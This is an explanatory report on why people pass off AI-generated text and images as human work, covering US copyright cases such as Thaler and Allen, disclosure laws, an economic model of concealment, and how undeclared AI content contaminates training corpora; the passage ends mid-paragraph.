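# Why people pass off AI-generated content as human, and what this does to AI training data

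## How a false claim of human authorship reaches a training corpus

Undeclared AI content is text, images or sound that AI made wholly or largely and that someone presents as human work, or supplies without declaring whether and how they used AI when the recipient asked. Book retailers, stock-image libraries and academic journals ask for these declarations, and they depend heavily on the supplier's honesty because editors often cannot tell machine prose from human prose by reading it.

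Suppliers have financial reasons to hide their use of AI. In the law review article *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor (2025) describes two from the creative industries. US copyright protects only what humans created (the human authorship requirement), so a producer who admits that a model did the work may lose that protection. Many consumers also rate a work lower once they believe AI made it, even if they could not tell from the work itself. The loss of value, trust or reward when people learn of AI use is called the disclosure penalty.

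Companies that build AI models also have an interest in these statements, because they often want to know how much of a training corpus, the collection of text, images or sound a model learns from, was made by people. One reason is model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety in models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier models. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues explain in *SynthSentry* (2026) that these models lose rare facts and unusual phrasing before they lose fluency, so a damaged model's output can still read well.

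### From a freelancer's pitch to a model

In April 2025 Business Insider published two first-person essays under the byline Margaux Blanchard, one about remote work and parenthood and one about having a first child at 45. In May Wired ran a Blanchard feature on couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade publication Press Gazette that at least six outlets had carried the byline. Press Gazette could not trace many of the people in the stories, or any journalist named Margaux Blanchard. An editor had raised the alarm after Blanchard pitched him a piece on a former mining town that does not exist.

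The Blanchard case shows how the route to a training corpus begins, when a writer uses a model and sells the text as their own. Business Insider reportedly pays about $230 for a commissioned piece, and Wired's fees for long reported features start at around $2,500, although Tobitt could not confirm that Blanchard received either sum. Naked Politics, a small British site, did pay Blanchard £75.

Then an editor has to accept the piece. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Wired's managers admitted the wedding story had gone out without a proper fact-check or a senior edit. They became suspicious when the writer would not supply the details Wired's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor ran the story through two detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote it, and both rated it likely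 human. Only a closer look at the story's details persuaded Wired that it was an AI fabrication. Business Insider never publicly said that its two essays were written by AI. It took them down on August 19, within hours of an inquiry from Press Gazette, with a note that they fell short of its standards. AI authorship of those two essays is therefore strongly suspected but not confirmed.

By then the essays had been online for about four months, long enough for a crawler to find them. Common Crawl, a foundation whose archive is used to train many language models, scans the public web and publishes each scan for anyone to download. It released 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, or one every five or six weeks, so a page that stays up from April to August has roughly three chances to be captured. Common Crawl does not capture every page, but when it does capture one, deleting the original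 does not by itself remove the archived copy.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the 71 scans in that archive and corrected the detector results for known error rates. They estimated that, among pages with at least 500 characters of real text, about 24% of those in the August 2026 scan contained text that AI had generated or edited. This is only an upper limit on the share of those pages with undeclared AI content, because a detector cannot tell whether a site owner claimed that a person wrote the page.

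Essays can also reach a training corpus through a licensing deal. In *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), OpenAI announced that the German publisher's content would help train its models, and named Business Insider among the brands covered. The Indian newspaper Business Standard carried a report that the deal was worth tens of millions of euros and ran for three years, a term that includes April 2025. The two essays were therefore on a covered site while the contract was in force, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI received them or trained on them.

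Corpus builders next filter the raw web text, which is mostly poor, and throw much of it away. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Builders pick a reference set of "high-quality" text, train a small classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, score every page, and keep the top slice. The reference set can come from people or from a good enough language model. *Gaperon* (2025) points out that the classifier for DCLM, a well-known open corpus, learned to favor text resembling AI-generated instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Such a filter scores a page by its resemblance to the reference set, regardless of who wrote it.

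How much machine text survives filtering depends heavily on the pipeline. Poison Fountain is a project that feeds generated pages to crawlers to spoil their data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that 0.1% of the project's text passed DCLM's filters, 13.0% passed FineWeb's and 50.8% passed those of C4, an older corpus. The pages mostly imitate technical documentation, so these figures are a poor guide to whether a polished magazine essay would get through.

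A new model learns from whatever text remains after filtering. According to company disclosures reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 base model only on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic (model-generated) data. But DeepSeek also observed that some of those web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The disclosures list hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement as things DeepSeek filters out, but not machine-written text.

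Contamination is synthetic data in a corpus that its builders believe is human-written. DeepSeek's pages were contamination until somebody noticed them. The company does not report whether the pages labeled the answers as AI output. They may well have, and a crawler can remove or ignore a label. Contamination can therefore happen without anyone lying, so a count of contaminated pages is a bad measure of dishonesty.

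### How anyone can tell where an item came from

The provenance of an item is where it came from, who or what made it, and how it was changed. An honest record of the Minecraft story's provenance would include the writer's name, the model, and Wired's edits. Corpus builders rarely have such a record, so they rely on provenance signals, which are anything that lets a person infer provenance.

Declarations are one such signal, and some companies now sell access to them. Created by Humans, a platform that licenses books to AI developers, verifies an author's identity and then has the author tick a box confirming that no AI was used in the text. In Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025), chief executive Trip Adler said the company promises AI firms entirely human-made content and wants "a very clean database of human-generated works." The identity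 check establishes who the author is, but the ticked box is the only evidence the article mentions of how the book was written.

An author has something to gain by ticking the box. The Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform* mention a recent training deal that paid several thousand dollars a title, though other authors have received less. Self-published authors can join. Once a license takes effect, the author cannot withdraw the book until the term ends, and a training license may last as long as the copyright. A false claim would therefore be hard to undo, though there is no public evidence that anyone on the platform has made one.

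Other signals are in the file or accompany it. Metadata is information that travels with an item, such as a note in an image file naming the program that made it. A watermark is a detectable pattern that the generating model embeds in the content itself, such as a slight statistical preference for certain words. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of 49 policy documents, shows that public debate often uses "watermarking" for every labeling method. An early date can also indicate human authorship. A page that Common Crawl archived in 2019 was almost certainly written by a person, since hardly anyone had a capable text generator then.

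People turn to detector scores when other signals are missing. Two numbers measure a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of AI items that a detector or filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human items that it wrongly marks as AI. If an editor has 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, and a detector flags 80 of those 100 along with 9 of the 900 human ones, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. About one in ten of the flagged essays is human. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were by AI, the same detector would flag about 8 of them and 10 human ones, so more than half of the flagged essays would be human.

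Wired's two detectors missed too much AI text. Binoculars, one of the programs that Visokay and colleagues tested, had the same problem and caught only about 15% of AI text on a benchmark in languages other than English.

### Cases that people confuse

The Minecraft story, if Wired is right about it, is fully generated, whereas a column that a person writes and a model tidies is AI-edited. Definitions differ on whether to count AI-edited work. Visokay and colleagues count any text that a model generated or revised. Fábrega and colleagues count a work if it includes any direct portion of generated material, so the column qualifies only if some of the model's own wording remains. Noti-Victor instead distinguishes using AI for the creative heart of a work from using it as an assistant. The column uses AI as an assistant, and it becomes undeclared AI content only if the newspaper asked about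 editing help and the writer kept silent. Two surveys that use different definitions can therefore report very different rates of AI use even if their respondents are equally honest.

People sometimes wrongly suspect human work of being AI-generated. The clearest examples are web pages from before 2022 that detectors flag as AI-generated, and Visokay and colleagues used such pages to estimate how often their detectors err. Recent cases are harder to settle. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had marked nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who discuss the episode, note that nobody has reached a conclusive finding, and the detector score cannot provide one.

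Finally, builders add some synthetic data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines how best to do this. A model rewrites ordinary web text into a structured form such as a tutorial, and one setup alone produced more than 10 million documents. DeepSeek was careful with its base model, but it used thousands of prepared reasoning examples, some from its own models, to build its later R1 model. Builders who know that text is synthetic can check it, limit its share or leave it out.

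Corpus builders can do none of this with undeclared material. The same paragraph from the same model is ordinary synthetic data if they know its origin and contamination if they don't. Myakala and colleagues point out that one of the best-known remedies for model collapse, keeping human data in the mix alongside synthetic data, assumes that somebody can tell the two apart.

### The question in three links

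Whether false claims of human authorship damage AI models comes down to a chain of three questions:

1. Do rewards for human work cause people to misreport their use of AI?
2. Does that misreporting spoil the provenance signals that corpus builders use?
3. Do spoiled signals make the resulting models worse?

Any step in this chain may fail. People may hide AI use out of embarrassment or because nobody asked, in which case changing the rewards would change little. Some corpus builders may also never check whether a text was declared human-written. The quality classifiers described above use the text of a page and ignore its declarations, so a false declaration probably matters more to a buyer of licensed books than to someone filtering a web crawl. Some contamination may also do no measurable harm. Myakala and colleagues found that it caused no loss of accuracy in a small fine-tuning test.

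Each question calls for different evidence. Legal texts show what the rules reward, and economic models such as *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) predict when a creator who cares about audience reaction and platform enforcement would conceal AI use. Experiments with audiences measure the disclosure penalty. Authors' accounts and marketplace records come closest to showing why people misreport, but they overrepresent those who confessed or got caught. Whether misreporting makes the signals unreliable can be tested with audits that compare detected AI use with declared use, and with tests of filters and detectors. The main evidence of harm to models comes from training experiments, in which researchers control the amount of synthetic text in the training data and measure its effect on the model's output.

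## Legal rules that reward a claim of human authorship

Copyright gives people a reason to claim that a work is human-made. In the United States, a person who writes, draws or records something original automatically gets copyright and can stop others from copying and selling the work. Material made by a machine gets no copyright, so a seller who passes off a model's output as their own is also claiming exclusive rights that the law does not give them.

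### Who counts as an author

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" but does not define an author. American courts have consistently taken the word to mean a human being. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, lists the precedents. Appeals courts refused copyright for a wildflower garden, held that a text credited to divine beings needs some human creativity to qualify, and rejected a copyright suit brought in the name of a monkey that had photographed itself.

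The leading case on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused because the application identified no human author, and a district court and then the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*, by the law firm Reed Smith, recounts the case.

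The appeals judges relied mainly on the wording of the Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow and children can inherit certain rights, and an applicant has to give the author's nationality. These provisions make little sense for a machine. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, so the ruling stands, but it does not bind courts in other parts of the country.

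Thaler had said the machine worked autonomously, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*, neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has drawn a clear line.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that using AI to assist a human creator does not affect copyright protection. In the Office's view, copyright covers whatever a person created in a work that also contains AI material, but not purely AI-generated material. The Office also concludes that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count as authorship, at least with the tools generally available when it wrote the report. It decides everything else case by case.

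The reasoning on prompts comes from older disputes about commissioned work, which the 2026 brief collects. One court held that a woman who described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the software they wrote. Another held the same of a home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But a man who assembled maps and gave a printer detailed directions could be the author of the result, because the printer only transcribed his work. On the Office's view, someone who prompts an image generator is like the home builder, because the user supplies an idea and the model determines most of what the picture looks like.

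### What an applicant must declare, and what a false claim costs

A creator can own the copyright in a work without registering it. But an owner in the United States generally has to register before suing for infringement, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a page from Thaler's side. Prompt registration also lets the owner claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for a willfully infringed work. A registration certificate normally creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are correct. So if an applicant falsely claimed to be the author, the copier has to produce evidence that a machine did the work.

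In return, applicants must declare any material they did not create, if it is more than minimal, and exclude it from the claim. This requirement also covers public-domain text and other people's work, and in March 2023 the Copyright Office issued guidance applying it to AI. IPWatchdog's *Author of AI-Generated Work Rejected by Copyright Office Says Lack of Protection* (2024) explains that applicants must disclaim the AI-generated portions and disclose the use of AI tools. The Office accepts declarations as short as "new artwork" for what the applicant made and "some preexisting material" for what they exclude.

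A false declaration can have three consequences under the Copyright Act. If the Office discovers the falsehood during examination, it refuses registration. If the truth comes out later, section 411(b) lets a court disregard the certificate, but only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that an honest mistake about the law also counts as lack of knowledge, so an applicant who sincerely misunderstood the AI rules can keep the registration. Section 506(e) makes it a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application, with a fine of up to $2,500.

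Courts enforce section 411(b). The 2026 brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, a 2023 case that was not about AI, in which a judge invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's contribution. But an owner faces that risk mainly after suing, when the defendant has a reason to investigate how the work was made. The fine is small compared with the damages that a registration can make available.

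The Office would also struggle to catch a false claim by itself, because it examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it.

### An image that the Office had already heard of

*Allen v. Perlmutter* shows how the system works when an applicant does not disclose the use of AI. In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. On September 21 he applied to register the copyright. The application named him as sole author, excluded no part of the picture from his claim and did not mention AI.

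The Office found out because the prize had made national news. An examiner wrote to Allen asking for his prompts. He declined, but described the kind of instructions he had given and said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four images for each prompt. Allen picked one, generated variations on it, and settled on a version. He then fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the image with another program.

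The examiner agreed that Allen's edits added some creative authorship, and offered to consider a registration limited to them. Allen refused because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office rejected the application and then two requests to reconsider. In its final decision, in September 2023, it concluded that the Midjourney image remained substantially present in the finished work and that Allen had to disclaim it.

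Allen sued in September 2024. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that in his August 2025 motion he stressed that the Office did not accuse him of copying anyone and that the picture had won an art competition. He also argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard to his use of Midjourney. The government replied that the effort behind his 624 prompts is irrelevant. It argued that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, that its training data and the random noise from which each image starts largely determine the picture, and that choosing a favorite from the results does not make Allen its author.

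The case may not settle the wider question. The judge is reviewing the Office's decision on the Office's own record, and the government argues that the court should overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A win for the Office could therefore mean only that it treated this one picture reasonably. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on July 7, and later news coverage mentions no decision.

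The evidence does not prove that Allen was trying to hide his use of AI. When he applied, the Office had not yet issued its AI guidance, although applicants already had a general duty to exclude other people's material. He had also been open with the public. The New York Times reported in 2022 that his entry at the fair carried the credit "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney".

In a similar earlier dispute, Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without disclaiming its Midjourney images, and the Office learned about them from Kashtanova's social media posts. In February 2023 it decided to replace the certificate with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images. An applicant who used Midjourney without mentioning it online would probably have kept the original certificate.

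### Does the rule make people hide their use of AI?

Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that copyright law rewards a claim of human authorship, because material without a human author falls into the public domain, where anyone can copy it for free. Noti-Victor adds that what an applicant declares to the Copyright Office usually becomes public, since registrations are searchable and some now state which parts AI produced. An honest applicant may therefore lose protection for part of the work and also face the disclosure penalty.

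In June 2023, a director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the visuals in the opening credits. Critics called this unethical and lazy, and Marvel responded that AI was only one of the tools its artists had used. Such criticism gives other studios a reason not to disclose their use of AI, even when copyright is not at stake.

The copyright half of the argument is weaker than it first looks, because authors who disclose AI use often lose little or no protection. Using AI for research or to tidy sentences does not affect copyright, and someone who combines AI images with their own text keeps the copyright in the text. The Office says that Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had claimed only his own contribution. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office,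 put the number of registrations that declare AI material in line with its guidance at more than 6,000 by April 2026. The Office had counted only hundreds in January 2025.

The rule does affect people whose work is almost entirely machine-made. Someone who prompts a model for a novel and changes a few sentences can honestly claim copyright in little more than those changes, but a false claim to have written the whole book would cover all of it until somebody proved otherwise. These works also matter most for training data, because a corpus builder who mistakes such a book for human writing adds a whole volume of model output to the corpus.

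These rules matter only to authors who care about copyright, and many sellers have little reason to. A freelancer who sells an essay for a flat fee has the money before anyone copies it, and the owner of a web page full of advertisements earns from visits. Most of them will never register anything or go to court, so they never face the Copyright Office's questions. The law probably affects them indirectly, through their customers. A publisher cannot easily stop others from copying a text that no human wrote, so it has a reason to make the freelancer promise that the work is human-written. The freelancer then has a reason to make that promise whether or not it is true.

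Statutes and rulings show what a person stands to gain or lose, but not how often people lie to get a copyright. They also don't show whether a person knew the rule, cared about it, or had some other reason for keeping quiet. Thaler named his machine on the form, and Allen and Kashtanova had both said publicly that they used Midjourney. None of these disputes involves someone who demonstrably hid AI use to obtain a copyright, and anyone who did so successfully would not appear in a dispute.

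The registration figures are also hard to interpret. Going by its usual yearly total, the Office would have handled about 1.5 million applications in the three years or so after the 2023 guidance. The 6,000 registrations with declared AI material are roughly 0.4% of that. The share could be this low because many applicants hid their use of AI, or because most either had not used AI or had used it only as an assistant, which does not have to be declared. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the works themselves.

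Noti-Victor proposes several remedies:

- Creative industries could certify human-made work, or adopt tools that record a work's provenance from the moment someone makes it.
- Legislators could require disclosure.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against sellers who leave out information about a work's origin in a way that misleads buyers.
- Courts could apply the doctrine of copyright misuse to owners who claim AI material as their own.

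Copyright misuse is the most severe of these for the individual owner. A court that finds misuse refuses to enforce the copyright, even in the parts a human created. A novelist who claimed 20 AI-written chapters along with ten of their own would lose control over all 30, a considerably greater loss than the $2,500 fine. But misuse is mainly a defense that an accused copier raises, so, like section 411(b), it affects only people who try to enforce their copyright.

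Certifying work as human-made will spread only if buyers will pay for it, and dishonest sellers can lie to get certified. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* notes that a 2023 federal disclosure bill gained little political support, and that the FTC's AI work had until then focused on competition and personal data.

Publishers have long sold ghostwritten books without telling anyone. Noti-Victor accepts that the law has never required authors to reveal how they made a work, and that a hidden ghostwriter breaks no rule, but argues that buyers care about reading another human being, which a ghostwriter still is. Copyright law also separates the two cases, because a publisher can buy the rights to a ghostwriter's text from its human author, while a model's text has no author and therefore no rights to buy.

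### Countries with a different rule

Lawmakers can choose whether copyright rewards people for hiding AI use, as British and Indian law show. Both recognize computer-generated works. When such a work has no traditional human author, they treat the person who caused its creation, or made the arrangements for it, as the author. In principle, that person can admit that a program produced the work and still claim copyright.

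Thaler tested this in India with the image he had tried to register in the United States. The Indian Copyright Office rejected his application on August 31, 2026, but for a different reason, according to Setindiabiz's *AI and Copyright in India*. The registrar accepted that the image was original but objected that the application named Thaler's AI system, DABUS, as the author, because DABUS is not a legal person. Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has represented Thaler, called the decision an important first for India. In *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*, Abbott (2026) wrote that Thaler's side had proposed naming Thaler as the author while explaining that AI generated the image, and that it now plans to appeal to get that result.

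If the appeal succeeds, an Indian owner of such a system could be honest about the machine's role and keep the copyright. That may not help ordinary users of commercial chatbots. Thaler built, owned and ran his own system, which few people do. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, points out that the decision offers a route to copyright for someone who controls the inputs and the creative process, but much less certainty for someone who only prompts, selects or edits.

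Canada's copyright registry accepted an image called *Suryast* with two authors, Ankit Sahni and an AI tool named RAGHAV. Sahni took a photograph, and the tool reworked it with new colors and brushstrokes. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, has asked a court to review the registration. CIPPIC says Sahni defends the joint credit as an honest record of how he and the tool made the picture. Canada's music publishers have since joined the case to argue that only humans can be authors, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

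Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that the US Copyright Office refused to register the same picture, and that Sahni sued in California on May 8, 2026. Sahni's open declaration of AI use led to this lawsuit, but it earned a certificate in another country. Nobody has compared how often people declare AI use under the two systems. Such a comparison would test Noti-Victor's argument more directly than any court ruling.

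### Laws that require disclosure

Several governments have passed laws that discourage false claims of human authorship, but most of the duties fall on companies that build AI tools, and few fall on people who sell AI work as their own.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form, but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Professional users must disclose deepfakes and any AI text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A magazine that edits its freelancers' essays would usually qualify for this exception. Article 50 therefore probably would not have required a label on the Blanchard essays even if it had applied to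 them, and it does not require one on a novel.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market by that August until February 2027 to begin marking their output. As of early December 2026, providers of newly launched generators have to mark their output, while providers of older ones may have longer, depending on the final text of the amendment. The proposed delay did not cover the disclosure duties of professional users.

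California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. These companies must offer the public a free tool for checking whether their own system made an item. They must also embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and let users choose whether to add a visible one, so a seller can leave the visible label off. The hidden disclosure isn't required for text, so it doesn't help people building training corpora identify AI-written web pages. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file.

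China's labeling measures come closest to regulating the seller directly. Since September 1, 2025, they have required AI services to add both visible labels and hidden metadata to what they generate. They also prohibit maliciously removing, altering or forging a label. A person who posts AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. This is close to a general legal duty to make the kind of declaration that American publishers and marketplaces ask for by contract.

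The Chinese rules also leave ways around the labels. A user can ask an AI service for output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. Platforms must then mark a post as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it that way, as possibly AI-generated if there is no metadata but the user declares AI use, and as suspected if there is neither but the platform finds traces of AI. A user who strips the metadata and stays silent has broken the rules, but the platform can detect this only if it recognizes the content as machine-made.

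## Economic models of the choice to declare or conceal

A person who removes an AI label and says nothing is betting that the gain from passing the content off as human outweighs the risk of detection. Economists model this choice by specifying what people gain from each option, assuming that they take the one that benefits them most, and calculating how many will choose each. The results depend on these assumptions, so they cannot prove that people behave this way, but they can show what would make concealment worthwhile and how a rule would change that.

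*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, by Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra, contains the model closest to the question. It describes a platform such as YouTube that takes a commission on what each item earns, requires creators to declare AI use, and runs a detector to catch those who don't.

### What each choice pays

Each creator makes one item and has three options:

- Human work pays 1 − r − c.
- Concealed AI pays (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc.
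- Declared AI pays (1 − r)fv − δc.

The value that audiences put on a human-made item is set to 1, as the unit of measurement. The platform keeps a share r as commission, and making the item by hand costs the creator c. Using AI cuts that cost to a fraction δ of c and produces an item of quality v, which can be above or below 1.

Audiences value an item less once it carries an AI label. The item keeps a fraction f of its value, so 1 − f is the disclosure penalty. The fraction f might be low for a poet whose readers want to hear from a person and high for someone who makes product diagrams. The detector catches hidden AI with probability β. A creator caught hiding it keeps only a further fraction k of the value, because audiences now distrust them, and also faces a sanction p, such as a lower ranking or lost advertising income. A hidden item that escapes the detector earns its full value v.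 The square brackets hold the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra draw their charts with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. The table also uses two illustrative values: δ = 0.5, which means AI halves the creator's costs, and v = 1.2, which means an audience that doesn't know about the AI values the result 20% above human work.

| Value kept under an AI label (f) | Human work | Concealed AI, no sanction | Concealed AI, sanction of 0.3 | Declared AI |
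|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.041 | −0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.409 | 0.283 | 0.422 |

Without a sanction, a creator with f = 0.5 does best by hiding the use of AI. A sanction of 0.3 makes hiding unattractive, but the creator then works by hand instead of declaring, because declared AI work would bring in less than human work. A creator with f = 0.8 declares even without a sanction, and one with f = 0.2 works by hand in every case.

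When there is no sanction, a creator who uses AI declares it only if f is above (1 − β)/(1 − βk). With these settings the cutoff is 0.77, so creators declare AI use only if the label lowers the item's value by less than about 23%. If the detector caught 90% of hidden AI, that limit would rise to about 64%. The quality of the AI and the money it saves do not affect the cutoff.

### How hard the platform chooses to police

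Wu, Zhang and Mehra assume that f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example with no sanction, about 28% of creators work by hand, 49% hide their use of AI and 23% declare it. People with the lowest f have too much to lose from detection, and those with the highest f lose little by being honest, so those who conceal are the people with intermediate f.

The platform sets its sanction to maximize its commission, which depends on audience engagement. In the example, the best sanction for the platform is 0.243, just enough to end concealment. Slightly more than half of the former concealers return to working by hand, and the rest start to declare their AI use.

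With the other settings unchanged, the best sanction rises from zero to about 0.31 as AI improves from v = 0.84 to v = 1.3. It stays there until v reaches about 1.88, although some creators in this range hide their AI use despite the sanction. Beyond 1.88 the best sanction is zero, nobody works by hand, 77% of creators hide their use of AI and 23% declare it. The platform stops enforcing disclosure because labels reduce engagement with content that audiences would otherwise like.

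The platform may drop the whole requirement earlier. Mandatory disclosure earns the platform more than detection alone only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. In the example, that means v between about 0.64 and 1.36. The gain is small. At v = 1.2, the rule raises the platform's revenue by 2.6%. Creators as a group always earn less under the rule. Total quality, measured without the audience's discount, rises if AI work is worse than human work and falls if it is better.

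These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real market. The value of k in particular is an assumption, and f would have to come from experiments with audiences.

### Assumptions that favor honesty

The model's detector is as likely to misjudge human work as AI work, so at 60% accuracy it wrongly flags 40% of human items. Wu, Zhang and Mehra remove this problem by assuming that every wrongly flagged creator appeals successfully at no cost. A modest cost of appealing would change the result. For example, a creator with f = 0.5 who faces a sanction of 0.3 earns 0.200 from human work and 0.170 from declared AI work. If an appeal cost more than 0.075, or 15% of the cost of making the item, this creator would do better to use AI and declare it.

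The detector's accuracy is also fixed in the model, but people who want to hide AI use can lower it by rewriting the text, stripping the metadata or switching tools. If the same creator could cut the chance of detection from 60% to 54%, concealment would again pay slightly better than human work, even with the sanction.

There is some evidence that creators adapt. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied a digital art platform that first required artists to declare AI use and later began labeling work automatically from file metadata. Evasion fell after the first change and rebounded after the second. Du and colleagues conclude that artists learned to work around a predictable check. The study compares behavior just before and just after each change on one platform, so its results would also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Still,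 the rebound contradicts the simple expectation that adding detection to a disclosure rule makes people more honest.

Du and colleagues also found that works without a label gained engagement and sales once automatic labeling began, apparently because buyers took a missing label as a sign of human work. In the model, a hidden item that escapes detection earns only its ordinary value v, so this bonus would make concealment more tempting than it is in the model.

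The standard economic theory of voluntary disclosure gives a more hopeful prediction. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones do so. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to prove their quality, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unraveling. It depends on inexpensive proof, but a human author has little to offer beyond a statement that an AI user can copy word for word.

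Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) propose in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* that creators, instead of proving their factual claims, stake money on them and forfeit it if a jury finds the claims false. A jury would have much more trouble establishing who wrote a paragraph than checking a fact.

### The cost to people who train models

The model includes creators, a platform and an audience, but nobody who buys or collects the content to train AI. It therefore leaves out an externality, a harm that a decision does to someone with no say in it. A creator who hides AI use weighs the audience's reaction and the platform's sanction. Each hidden item also makes a missing label a slightly less reliable sign that a person made the content, but the creator doesn't bear that harm.

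The formulas can be used to estimate how much AI content could enter a training corpus as human work. Suppose a company building a corpus treats every item without an AI label as human. In the example with a disclosure rule and no sanction, 28% of all items are human and 49% are hidden AI. The detector misses 40% of the hidden AI items, or 19% of all items, so about 41% of the items the company treats as human are AI. At the sanction that is best for the platform, that figure is zero, but only because concealment reduces engagement at the level of AI quality in the example.

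When v is about 1.36, the platform earns the same with or without a disclosure rule, so it has no financial reason to prefer either. The difference matters to anyone building a training corpus from the unlabeled items. With the rule and its best sanction, about 6% of those items are AI-generated, so they are a usable source of human material. If the platform relies on detection alone, about 75% are AI-generated, although nobody has lied, since the platform never asked for disclosure.

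Corpus builders can attract more human work by paying for it, as licensing platforms now do, but unless somebody checks, the payment also rewards concealment. Suppose creators receive a bonus for each item without an AI label. A human creator always gets it, a concealer gets it whenever the detector fails, and someone who declares AI use never does. In the example with no sanction, a bonus of 0.1, or 10% of the value of a human-made item, raises the share of creators who work by hand from 28% to 43% but cuts the share who declare AI use from 23% to 14%. In this case, the creator with f = 0.8 switches from declaring to hiding for a bonus between about 0.034 and 0.35, and to human work for a larger one. With a sanction of 0.3, this creator never hides, and switches from declaring to human work once the bonus exceeds about 0.22.

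*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Lundström-Imanov, 2026) does include the companies that buy training data. It proposes a subsidy for human data and argues that, when only producers know where their data came from, no scheme based solely on observing producers can always reach the best outcome. That argument fits the bonus calculation. The details are less reliable, because the paper only sketches its proofs and its formula makes the subsidy smaller when model collapse is more costly, when one would expect the opposite.

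*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models the same externality as a game between pairs of people who produce something together. In one setting, a human contribution costs 2 to make and is worth 4.5, half of which goes to the partner. An AI contribution costs 1.5 and is worth as much as a human one while few people use AI, but it loses value as use spreads, because later models train on the output.

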